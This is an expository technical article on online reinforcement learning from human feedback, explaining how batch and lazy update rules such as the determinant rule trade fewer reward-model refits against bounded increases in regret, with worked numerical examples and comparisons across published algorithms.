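# Batch and lazy updates in online RLHF and their regret guarantees

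## Online RLHF, regret and what counts as an update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a system to make sequences of decisions when nobody can write down a good reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In RLHF, people say which of two examples of behaviour they prefer, and a learning algorithm (the learner) fits a reward function to their choices. Engineers have used RLHF in robotics and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models, since annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to score one.

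Offline RLHF works from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. In online RLHF, the learner produces new behaviour during training, has people judge it, refits the reward model and retrains its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the purpose as collecting new preference data adaptively to improve both the reward model and the policy.

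In this loop, a learner that refits after every label uses new information immediately but has to wait for a person each time. Refitting less often reduces the waiting, but the learner then acts on an out-of-date estimate between updates. Under a batch scheme, the learner collects many comparisons, has them labelled together and then refits. Under a lazy scheme, when it refits depends on how much new information the comparisons carry. The theory of these schemes concerns how much the delay adds to regret. The fullest treatment for RLHF is *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), whose algorithm LRPO-OD (lazy randomized preference optimization with optimal design) combines lazy updates with a method for selecting the comparisons to label.

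### One round

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Running a policy from a random starting state produces a trajectory, the record of states visited and actions taken. A trajectory could be a few seconds of a robot walking, or one answer from a language model, where each word is an action.

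In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ of the protocol of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the learner selects two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$, and runs each once. This gives two trajectories, $\tau_t$ and $\tau'_t$, which form a comparison. The learner may then query a judge, who returns a label $y_t$, equal to 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_t$ and 0 otherwise. A round can therefore pass without a label, and a label can come many rounds after the trajectories it refers to.

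Papers differ in what they compare the learner's trajectories with. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023) have the learner choose both policies anew in every round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained model or an approved controller. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin compare every trajectory with a single fixed one.

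Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' simpler algorithm, RPO, labels each comparison as it arrives. They point out that this requires keeping a human judge available throughout training, paying for a label on every pair even though many pairs are uninformative, and training a new policy in every round. Wang and colleagues similarly object that training would have to pause for human feedback at every iteration. As an invented but plausible example, suppose that a label takes an hour to come back. A thousand rounds with one label each would then mean 1,000 hours of waiting, or about six weeks around the clock. Sending the comparisons out in ten batches would reduce the wait to ten hours, provided enough annotators work in parallel to return each batch within an hour.

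### From labels to a reward estimate

To analyse what the learner can infer from labels, theorists need a form for the reward. The usual choice is linear:

$$r_{\theta^*}(s,a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(s,a) \rangle .$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe taking action $a$ in state $s$ and that the learner can compute. For a vehicle, they might be speed, energy use and distance from the kerb. The vector $\theta^*$ holds the true weights of those features in the judge's preferences, and the learner has to estimate it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$ and the feature vector has length at most $L$, where $B$ and $L$ are known.

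The features of a whole trajectory are the discounted sum of the features of its steps,

$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \phi(s_h,a_h), \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

so the total reward of a trajectory is $\langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau)\rangle$. The discount rate $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the effective length, or horizon, of a trajectory: 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Nobody can show a judge an infinite trajectory, but cutting it off does little harm. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the steps after the 460th contribute at most about 1% of the largest total reward possible. The value $V^{\pi}_{\theta^*}$ of a policy is the average total reward of its trajectories, which equals $\langle\theta^*,\phi(\pi)\rangle$ if $\phi(\pi)$ stands for the policy's average trajectory features. However complicated the policy, its value depends on only $d$ numbers.

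Summing features over steps limits what the reward can depend on. Pacchiano and colleagues allow any known feature vector of the whole trajectory, which could record, for example, whether a robot visited two places in the right order. The best policy may then have to depend on earlier steps, and the analysis becomes harder. With summed features, the learner can pass its estimated reward to a standard reinforcement learning method.

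The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that the judge prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$\mathcal P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\langle \theta^*, \phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\rangle\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When two trajectories have equal reward, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance of being preferred, a difference of 3 gives it 95%, and a difference of 5 more than 99%. At a difference of 5, the label is almost certain in advance, so the learner gains little from it. The bounds account for this effect through the constant $\kappa$, the largest inverse slope of the curve $\sigma$ over the reward differences that can occur. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses constants of the same kind to describe how hard it is to estimate rewards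 from preferences.

Since only reward differences enter the formula, adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory changes no label, and the learner can recover the reward only up to such a constant. This is harmless because the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. Surprisingly, noise in the labels helps. Wang and colleagues prove that if the judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, however small the gap, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Such labels give the order of the trajectories but not the size of the gaps between them, which the learner needs when choosing between a safe policy and a gamble. They also show that the learner has to know the shape of the curve $\sigma$.

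The Bradley–Terry model is also a strong assumption about people. It gives every trajectory a single score, so it cannot represent a judge (or a pool of judges) who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops the score for this reason and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a pairwise comparison. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep Bradley–Terry and leave richer preference models to future work.

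Given labelled comparisons, the learner estimates $\theta^*$ by maximum likelihood: it looks for the weights under which the observed labels would have been most probable. Write $x = \phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')$ for the feature difference of a comparison. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the vector of length at most $B$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, y \log \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle) + (1-y)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,x\rangle) \Big].$$

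This is logistic regression on feature differences, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. An update means refitting the model to newly collected labels, which takes little time compared with collecting them.

How far can the learner trust $\hat\theta$? The answer depends on which directions in feature space the comparisons have covered, and the design matrix keeps the account:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_x x x^\top ,$$

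where the sum runs over the labelled comparisons and $\lambda>0$ is a small constant that makes $V$ invertible from the start. Take two features, $\lambda = 1$, and ten labelled comparisons whose trajectories all differ by one unit of the first feature and agree on the second. Then $V$ is diagonal with entries 11 and 1. The learner has learned something about the first weight and nothing about the second. Had five of the ten pairs differed in the second feature instead, the entries would have been 6 and 6.

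The confidence ellipsoid turns this account into a statement about $\theta^*$. It is the set of all $\theta$ with

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V (\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2 .$$

In the lopsided example, the ellipsoid extends $0.30\beta$ from the estimate along the first axis and $\beta$ along the second; in the balanced one, it extends $0.41\beta$ along both. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that after about $t$ labels, a squared radius $\beta^2$ of order $\kappa\,[\log(1/\delta) + d\log(t/d)] + \lambda$ is enough for the ellipsoid to contain $\theta^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This radius grows as $\sqrt\kappa$, whereas the one in Pacchiano and colleagues' work grows as $\kappa$. A different matrix, built from the curvature of the likelihood, would remove the $\sqrt\kappa$ factor from the ellipsoid, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that the factor reappears in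 the regret bound and that $V$ takes less computation to maintain.

Two properties of this construction make lazy updating possible. First, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true parameter lies in the ellipsoids of all rounds simultaneously. A lazy learner needs this because it chooses its update times by looking at the data, and a guarantee for a single round fixed in advance could fail at a round chosen that way. Second, $V$ depends only on features and not on labels, so the learner can compute how much a set of comparisons would shrink the ellipsoid before anybody has judged them. The determinant rule, which triggers an update once the determinant of $V$ has grown by a set factor, relies on this second property.

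### Regret and the meaning of 1−δ

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define cumulative regret as the gap between the reward that an optimal policy would have collected and the reward that the learner did collect over time. With two policies per round, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues let each count by half:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(V^* - V^{\pi_t}) + (V^* - V^{\pi'_t})}{2},$$

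where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and all values are under the true parameter $\theta^*$. If the best policy is worth 10 and the learner runs policies worth 9 and 6, the round adds $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$. The learner never sees this number, since it does not know $\theta^*$. Regret is a yardstick for the analysis. A bound of order $\sqrt T$ means that the average regret per round falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so four times as many rounds halve it.

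The formula counts every round, whether or not anyone labels the comparison. Skipping a label therefore has no direct effect on regret, but it may increase regret later because the learner trains its policies on a poorer estimate. The formula also includes the comparison policy. If a learner always compares its best policy with a deliberately bad one, its regret increases by half the gap in every round and so grows in proportion to $T$.

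Other definitions are more lenient. Lee and colleagues also run two policies but count the shortfall of only one, reasoning that only that one will be deployed, so their bounds cannot be compared with those of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues by the power of $T$ alone. Pacchiano and colleagues use the half-and-half sum. They show that measuring the shortfall in win probabilities instead of rewards changes it only by constant factors if the feature and parameter vectors have length at most 1.

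The sum $R(T)$ also excludes the trajectories run while training a policy, which usually takes a great deal of trial and error. This makes sense if the training happens in a simulator. If it happens on a real robot or with real users, the regret bound covers only part of the loss. A regret bound also does not directly bound the suboptimality of the final policy, although Chen and colleagues note that one guarantee can be converted into the other under suitable conditions.

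Regret theorems in this field typically state that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $R(T)$ is at most some expression. The probability is over whole runs of the algorithm, which differ in their trajectories, labels and the learner's own random draws. With $\delta = 0.05$, the regret stays under the bound in at least 95% of runs, and the theorem puts no limit on it in the rest. This does not mean that 95% of the rounds within a run go well. If the theorem's assumptions are wrong, for example because the judges do not follow the Bradley–Terry model or the features miss something the judges care about, the theorem does not guarantee the bound for any value of $\delta$.

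Reducing $\delta$ enlarges the ellipsoid only slightly, because the squared radius depends on $\delta$ through a logarithm. With $d = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the bracket in the squared radius is about 49 at $\delta = 0.05$ and about 53 at $\delta = 0.001$. The user of LRPO-OD has to fix $\delta$ and $T$ before the start. The algorithm then splits the permitted failure probability among the possible failures, with $\delta/5$ for the ellipsoid and $\delta/(5T)$ for each policy it trains.

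The word "horizon" can mean two things in these theorems. Papers that build on the literature on bandits, problems in which each round consists of a single action, often use it for $T$, the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues call $T$ the time horizon, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses "a time horizon of T" in the same sense. This causes no confusion in a bandit problem, where every trajectory has length 1. In reinforcement learning, however, the horizon is the length $H$ of one trajectory, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting, and Pacchiano and colleagues write of a "T-round, H-horizon" process to keep the two apart. For 1,000 rounds of 200-step trajectories, $\sqrt T$ is about 32, but a reader who took $T$ for the trajectory length would get about 14. It is safest to keep "horizon" for trajectories and to call $T$ the number of rounds.

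### Updates, switches, queries and oracle calls

Claims that an algorithm is "efficient" or "updates rarely" can refer to quite different things. Wang and colleagues separate sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment, from query complexity, the number of times the learner queries a human evaluator. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) adds computational complexity. Setting an update schedule requires a slightly different list of four counts.

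An update is a refit of the reward model to new labels. A policy switch is a change in the policy that the learner runs. A query is a request for one label. An RL oracle call is one use of the subroutine that trains policies. Theorists assume such a subroutine so that their results don't depend on a particular training method. Given a reward parameter and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it returns, with high probability, a policy whose value under that reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. LRPO-OD sets $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt T$, about 0.03 for 1,000 rounds. In practice, an ordinary training method replaces the oracle. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used 30 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, per iteration.

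The four counts differ in LRPO-OD. In every round, the algorithm draws a reward parameter at random around its latest estimate and calls the oracle to train an exploring policy for that parameter. The comparison policy, which supplies the other trajectory, changes only at an update, when the algorithm calls the oracle once more with the new estimate. For illustration, suppose the algorithm starts with a comparison policy, runs for 1,000 rounds, updates 10 times and requests 400 labels. The table compares the resulting counts with those of RPO, which updates, queries and trains a policy in every round and uses the previous round's policy as its comparison policy.

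| Count over 1,000 rounds | RPO | LRPO-OD, illustrative | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates of the reward model | 1,000 | 10 | Waiting for annotators |
| Queries | 1,000 | 400 | Labelling |
| Switches of the exploring policy | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | Deployment |
| RL oracle calls | 1,000 | 1,010 | Computing |

The number of switches is "up to" 1,000 because two successive draws can lead to the same policy. This number includes installing the first policy. LRPO-OD's comparison policy adds 10 more switches.

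On these numbers, the lazy schedule cuts the pauses for feedback by a factor of 100 and labelling costs by 60%, but raises the number of training runs by 1%. It greatly helps a team with slow annotators, but by itself does nothing for a team short of computing power. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list the oracle call in every round among the limitations of their method. However, all exploring policies within a batch come from the same estimate and the same ellipsoid, so a team with enough machines could train them in parallel. If somebody has to test and approve each new policy before it runs on a real machine or in front of users, they still have a thousand policies to check, even with only ten updates.

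Wang and colleagues separate the counts differently, by placing an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory and the interface is not yet certain enough to supply one, the interface requests $m$ labels on the same comparison and then revises its set of plausible rewards once. Each update therefore uses $m$ queries, and the total number of queries depends on how hard the reward is to learn, not on how long policy training runs.

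A learner could also keep one exploring policy for a whole batch. In the example, with ten batches and two new policies for each, this would reduce the oracle calls to about 20 and lower the number of switches too. But the trajectories within a batch would then differ only through chance events while the same two policies run. The regret theorem for LRPO-OD does not cover such a learner because it assumes a fresh random draw in every round.

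## Deciding when to update

A learner that postpones updates needs a rule for when to make them. The usual rule in the theory measures information through the design matrix rather than counting rounds, because a hundred comparisons of nearly identical trajectories provide less information than five that differ in an untested feature. The rule comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). In the problem the paper studies, the learner picks an action, described by a vector, from the set available in each round and sees a noisy reward whose average is linear in that vector. The paper's main algorithm, OFUL, is optimistic, meaning that in every round it searches over all available actions and all parameters in the confidence ellipsoid for the pair with the highest reward. The paper introduced lazy updates to reduce the heavy computation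 this search requires.

### The determinant rule

With a single feature, the design matrix is a number, $V = \lambda + \sum x^2$. If $\lambda = 1$ and the two trajectories in every comparison differ by one unit, $V$ is one plus the number of labelled comparisons. The running matrix $W$ also counts the comparisons gathered since the last update. Suppose the learner updates whenever $W$ exceeds $2V$. The first update comes after 2 comparisons, when $W$ reaches 3, and the second after 6, when $W$ reaches 7. The rest come after 14, 30, 62, 126, 254 and 510 comparisons, so a run of 1,000 rounds has eight updates. The delay does limited harm because the uncertainty about the weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt V$, so an estimate from half the data is only about $\sqrt 2$ times as uncertain.

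With several features, the determinant takes the place of the single number. The learner updates when

$$\det W > (1+C)\,\det V$$

for a constant $C>0$ that it chooses in advance. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to $\beta^d/\sqrt{\det V}$, so for a fixed $\beta$ the learner updates once the new data would shrink the volume by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$. Keeping track of the determinant is cheap, because adding a comparison multiplies it by a simple factor:

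$$\det(W + xx^\top) = \det W \,\big(1 + x^\top W^{-1}x\big).$$

The quantity $x^\top W^{-1}x$, the squared norm of $x$ under $W^{-1}$, is large when $x$ points in a direction that earlier comparisons have hardly covered. With $C=1$ and the earlier lopsided design matrix, whose diagonal entries are 11 and 1, the learner would need 12 more comparisons that differ in the first feature to trigger an update, but only 2 that differ in the second.

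The rule is close to "update when the data double" only if the new data lie along one direction. If they spread evenly over $d$ features, each eigenvalue of $V$ needs to grow only by a factor of $(1+C)^{1/d}$, an increase of about 7% for $d=10$ and $C=1$.

In the bandit algorithm, the learner still receives a reward in every round, and only the optimistic parameter stays fixed between updates. The learner keeps choosing the best action for that parameter, so its actions can change within a batch if the available actions change. In LRPO-OD, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues postpone the labels as well. Their pseudocode compares $\det W$ with its value at the last update, but their proof compares it with $\det V$. The two tests agree if the learner has every comparison labelled.

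### Counting the updates

We assume for now that every comparison in a batch gets a label, so $V$ equals $W$ after each update. The number of updates is easy to bound because the determinant must grow by a fixed factor between updates and cannot grow very fast. LRPO-OD labels only selected comparisons, so its regret proof needs a correction.

At the start, $\det V = \lambda^d$. After $k$ updates it is more than $(1+C)^k\lambda^d$. For a limit from above, let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d$ be the eigenvalues of $V$. The determinant is their product and the trace is their sum, and the geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. Hence

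$$\det V = \alpha_1\cdots\alpha_d \le \left(\frac{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_d}{d}\right)^d .$$

The matrix $\lambda I$ contributes $d\lambda$ to the trace, and each comparison contributes the squared length of its $x$. If no $x$ is longer than $X$, then after $T$ rounds

$$\det V \le \left(\lambda + \frac{TX^2}{d}\right)^d .$$

Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives

$$k \le \frac{d\,\log\!\big(1+TX^2/(\lambda d)\big)}{\log(1+C)} .$$

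In the one-feature example, the formula allows at most 9 updates in 1,000 rounds, and 8 occur. When $C=1$, doubling the length of the run raises the bound by at most $d$ updates.

In RLHF, $X = 2L/(1-\gamma)$ is the safe choice, because the features of one trajectory have length at most $L/(1-\gamma)$ and the difference between the features of two trajectories can be twice as long. The update count in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' theorem uses $L/(1-\gamma)$ instead, although the same paper uses the doubled value to define $\kappa$. The correction makes little difference because $X$ is inside a logarithm, and it adds at most $2d$ updates when $C=1$. For the same reason, long trajectories raise the count only slightly.

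The count is a worst-case bound, and it is tightest when the comparisons cover all $d$ directions evenly. If every $x$ lies in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the other eigenvalues stay at $\lambda$ and $r$ replaces $d$ in the formula. A learner with 100 features whose policies differ in only 5 of them would update far less often than the formula gives for $d = 100$.

### What the delay costs

Between updates the learner judges its uncertainty by the old matrix $V$, although the comparisons gathered so far would justify the larger matrix $W$. The determinant rule limits how much difference this makes. As long as it has not triggered an update, every vector $x$ satisfies

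$$x^\top V^{-1}x \;\le\; (1+C)\; x^\top W^{-1}x .$$

The proof uses the matrix $M = V^{-1/2}\,W\,V^{-1/2}$, which describes how much $W$ has grown relative to $V$. Since $W$ is $V$ plus terms of the form $xx^\top$, all eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ of $M$ are at least 1, so none of them can exceed their product. That product is $\det W/\det V$, which is at most $1+C$ before an update, so each $\mu_i$ is also at most $1+C$. Therefore $W \preceq (1+C)V$, and inverting both sides gives the inequality.

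The bound is tight when all the new information lies in one direction. For example, if $V = \mathrm{diag}(11, 1)$ and $W = \mathrm{diag}(11, 2)$, the squared norm of the second unit vector is 1 under $V^{-1}$ and $1/2$ under $W^{-1}$, which is the full factor of 2 that $C=1$ permits. Right after an update, $V$ and $W$ are equal, so there is no loss.

The step from norms to regret is easiest to see for OFUL. Suppose the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid. Because the learner is optimistic, its estimate of the reward of the chosen action is at least the true reward of the best action. The regret of the round is therefore at most the error in that estimate. Two parameters in the same ellipsoid can disagree about an action $x$ by at most $2\beta\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$. Replacing $V$ by $W$ costs a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, so over $T$ rounds

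$$R(T) \;\le\; 2\beta\sqrt{1+C}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{x_t^\top W_t^{-1}x_t}\,,$$

where $W_t$ contains everything gathered before round $t$. The matrix in this sum grows in every round, as it would if the learner never waited, and the standard bound on such sums holds for any sequence of vectors. The leading term of the regret bound thus grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+C}$. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has this factor plus a small extra term, $4\sqrt{d\log(T/d)}$, which does not grow with $\sqrt T$. LRPO-OD explores at random instead of optimistically, but its bound contains the same $\sqrt{1+C}$.

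Putting the two results together shows what a choice of $C$ buys.

| $C$ | Leading regret term grows by at most | Bound on updates, relative to $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.25 |

Halving the permitted number of updates squares the regret factor. Going from $C=0.1$ to $C=1$ eliminates most of the updates and raises the factor modestly, but beyond $C=3$ or so, each further reduction in updates raises it sharply. These factors apply to the bound, and the regret itself may rise by less. In a test with two-dimensional actions over 10,000 rounds, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the lazy version had similar regret to OFUL with about 350 times less computation. They also fixed the number of recalculations and varied $C$ between 0 and 1. Larger values gave lower average regret per round because the same number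 of recalculations covered more rounds. This is relevant to a team with a fixed number of updates, but it doesn't mean that a large $C$ reduces regret over a fixed number of rounds.

### Fixed and doubling schedules

Many teams would find it simpler to update every 100 rounds or to double the batch length each time. Neither schedule requires a matrix. The one-feature example shows how they compare over 1,000 rounds. The regret bound is proportional to the square root of $\sum_t x_t^2/V$, where $V$ is the value at the last update, so we can calculate how much each schedule increases the bound.

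| Schedule | Updates | Regret bound, relative to updating every round | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 rounds | 9 | 3.7 | $T$, to choose a suitable length |
| Batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds | 9 | 1.15 | Nothing |
| Determinant rule, $C=1$ | 8 | 1.19 | Features of every trajectory |

Fixed batches do badly here because the learner spends the first 100 rounds knowing nothing about the weight, when two or three labels would already have helped. Towards the end, it updates more often than it needs to. The update after round 900, for example, adds only 100 labels to the 800 it already has.

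For linear bandits, the counting argument above shows that fixed batches can last up to about $\sqrt T$ rounds without making the regret bound grow faster in $T$. In a batch of $m$ rounds, if the determinant grows by a factor of at most $1+C$, the regret bound increases by the same constant factor as under the determinant rule. The determinant can grow by more than that in at most $k$ batches, where $k$ is the bound on the number of updates under the determinant rule. Even if every round in those batches has the largest possible regret, they add at most $m\,k$ times that amount. Since $k$ is of order $d\log T$, batches of up to about $\sqrt T$ rounds add regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, which is no worse in $T$ than the regret without batching. But this still requires about $\sqrt T$ updates, or 1,000 in a million rounds, while the number needed under the determinant rule grows only like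 $\log T$.

All of this assumes that the learner refits to all its data at each update, but some methods only take a small step. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the reward model and let a policy compete against itself, with each trajectory's reward being the share of comparisons it wins. Each update is one step of an online learning method such as gradient descent. They prove that after $n$ updates the average policy is within $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(n)/n$ of one that no other policy beats, where $\mathrm{Reg}(n)$ is the regret of the online method, typically of order $\sqrt n$. The basic theorem assumes that the learner observes the exact win probabilities. If the learner keeps each policy for $m$ rounds, it makes only $T/m$ updates in $T$ rounds, and the guaranteed error grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$. A schedule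 taken from the determinant rule would not suit such a method, because with only $\log T$ updates the guaranteed error would shrink extremely slowly, however many comparisons went into each update.

Batches of doubling length do very well in the table because it covers only one feature, which is the ideal case for them. Suppose instead that there are two features and the first 500 comparisons all differ by one unit in the first feature, so that $V$ has entries 501 and 1. If the exploring policies then start to vary in the second feature, a learner on a doubling schedule may run for another 500 rounds without using any of the new information. Under the determinant rule with $C=1$, it would update after two comparisons. A doubling schedule can also update needlessly. If the responses in each new pair barely differ, the scheduled update changes almost nothing, whereas the determinant rule postpones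 it because the determinant hardly grows.

The doubling schedule also differs from the "doubling trick" of online learning, which handles an unknown run length $T$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note this difference for their own rule, which does not need the trick because its regret bound holds for all run lengths at once.

The determinant rule can also trigger updates too early when information spreads evenly over many features. With $d=10$ and $C=1$, if all eigenvalues grow together, the learner updates each time the data grow by 7%, though it could wait until the data had doubled and still keep every squared norm within a factor of 2. The proof bounding the added regret needs only the largest eigenvalue of $M$ to stay below $1+C$, so the learner can instead update when this eigenvalue passes $1+C$. This rule gives the same guarantee on the norms. The bound on the number of updates is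 also the same, because the determinant must have grown by at least a factor of $1+C$ by then. The learner must compute an eigenvalue in every round instead of a single product, but this takes little computation compared with training a policy.

The rule can also trigger updates too late if the judges' preferences change over time. Batches become longer as data accumulate, and late in a run the learner may go hundreds of rounds without a new label. The regret guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed $\theta^*$, but a practitioner could reasonably add a maximum batch length. Extra updates take labelling time but do not weaken the $\sqrt{1+C}$ bound on the norms. A final update at the end of the run may also be worthwhile. In the one-feature example, the last update comes after round 510, and nobody labels the remaining 490 comparisons. Labelling them would not change the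 run's regret, but it could improve the policy that the team deploys afterwards.

### Reward models that are not linear

The learner can track the determinant because the reward is linear in fixed features. If a neural network computes the reward and its internal features shift with every refit, the learner has no fixed matrix whose growth it could track. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Gu, 2023) addresses this problem for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards. Its motivation is similar to that of lazy labelling. A recommendation system can collect enormous amounts of data every minute, while deploying a new policy may take weeks.

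They replace the norm by a direct measure of how much a new point $z$ could still surprise the learner. Take two functions $f$ and $f'$ from the class that the learner considers possible, and ask how far they can disagree about $z$ while nearly agreeing on the stored points $z_s$:

$$D^2(z) = \sup_{f,f'} \frac{\big(f(z)-f'(z)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_s \big(f(z_s)-f'(z_s)\big)^2}.$$

Their version also gives less weight to noisy observations. If the stored points determine the value at $z$, any two functions that differ at $z$ also differ on the stored points, and $D^2(z)$ is small. For linear functions, $D^2(z)$ reduces to $z^\top V^{-1}z$. The learner adds up $D^2$ for all points gathered since the last update, measured against the data it had at that update, and recalculates its policy when the sum reaches a threshold $\chi$.

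In the linear case without weights, this sum equals $\sum_i(\mu_i-1)$, with the same eigenvalues $\mu_i$ as in the proof above. While the sum stays below $\chi$, every $\mu_i$ is below $1+\chi$, so delaying updates weakens the regret bound by the same factor as the determinant rule with $C=\chi$. When the sum reaches $\chi$, the determinant has grown by a factor of at least $1+\chi$, so the bound on the number of updates also carries over. Updates come a little later than under the determinant rule. With ten features, evenly spread data and $\chi=1$, they come after 10% growth instead of 7%.

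Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, use random selection instead of a running sum, following an earlier proposal by Kong and colleagues. Their algorithm keeps a small set of stored points alongside the full data. For each new point, it calculates a sensitivity, which resembles $D^2$ and is high when the stored points give little information about the new one. It then adds the point to the stored set with a probability roughly proportional to its sensitivity. If a point with a probability of 1/50 is selected, the algorithm stores 50 copies of it, so that the point counts once on average. The learner recalculates its policy only when the stored set changes, which becomes rare late in a run because most new points resemble earlier ones.

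For both methods, the number of updates depends on the eluder dimension of the function class, which takes the place of $d$. Velegkas and colleagues call a point dependent on earlier ones if any two functions in the class that are close on the earlier points must also be close on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no point depends on those before it. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is of order $d$ up to a logarithmic factor. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, it is at most the number of state–action pairs.

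Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule switches policies on the order of $H$ times this dimension. The count for Velegkas and colleagues has an additional factor, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class. In the linear case, both the dimension and this logarithm grow like $d$, so random selection gives on the order of $d^2H$ switches and the running sum gives $dH$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor $H$ arises because both algorithms estimate a separate value function for every step of a trajectory. LRPO-OD estimates one reward parameter for the whole trajectory, so its count lacks this factor.

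Infrequent updates can even help the analysis. In Zhao and colleagues' method, each new value function depends on all the data so far, so the proof has to cover every value function that could have arisen. Updating less often reduces the number of possible value functions, which tightens the bound.

These rules are hard to use with a neural reward model mainly because computing $D^2$ requires searching over all pairs of functions that the network could represent. Zhao and colleagues assume a subroutine that approximates it to within a constant factor. Neither paper covers preference labels. A rule of this kind could in principle treat a pair of trajectories as the point $z$ and the difference of their rewards as $f(z)$, and without noise weights the learner could evaluate it before the pair was labelled. The learner does not need $D^2$ when the reward is linear and preferences follow the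 Bradley–Terry model. This is a generalised linear model, in which a fixed curve links a linear score to the outcome, and Zhao and colleagues note that for such models the matrix still exists and the learner can still use its determinant to decide when to update.

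## Choosing the policies that gather each batch

Under the determinant rule, when the learner updates depends on which policies it runs. Two policies that behave alike add almost nothing to the determinant. Very different policies give more information, but any bad policy among them adds to the regret. The two standard ways to balance information against regret are optimism and randomised exploration. LRPO-OD uses randomised exploration, mainly because optimism over policies is too hard to compute.

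### Optimism for pairs of policies

Labels reveal only differences between trajectories, so the learner can be optimistic only about how much one policy improves on another. Under a reward parameter $\theta$, a policy $\pi$ improves on the comparison policy $\pi'$ by $\langle\theta,\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\rangle$. An optimistic learner looks for the policy with the largest improvement under the most favourable $\theta$ in the confidence ellipsoid. This amounts to maximising

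$$\langle\hat\theta,\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\rangle+\beta\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}},\qquad \|x\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}\,.$$

The first term is the estimated improvement, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. With the lopsided design matrix with diagonal entries 11 and 1, and $\beta=2$, a policy that differs from $\pi'$ by one unit of the well-tested first feature and has an estimated improvement of 0.5 scores $0.5+0.6=1.1$. A policy that differs by one unit of the second feature and has an estimated improvement of $-0.3$ scores $-0.3+2=1.7$, so the learner runs the second policy.

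Pacchiano and colleagues choose both policies optimistically. Their algorithm first discards every policy that some other policy beats by more than the uncertainty about the pair. It then runs the two remaining candidates whose average features differ most in the $V^{-1}$ norm. With high probability, the best policy is among the candidates, and no candidate falls short of it by more than a constant times the uncertainty about the pair. Since the algorithm runs the most uncertain pair, a round can have high regret only if its comparison is informative.

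Both methods are easy to use if the learner chooses from a short list. Sixteen candidate answers to one prompt form 120 pairs, all of which a computer can score. In a Markov decision process, however, the learner chooses among policies, and an environment with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, policies that pick a fixed action in each state.

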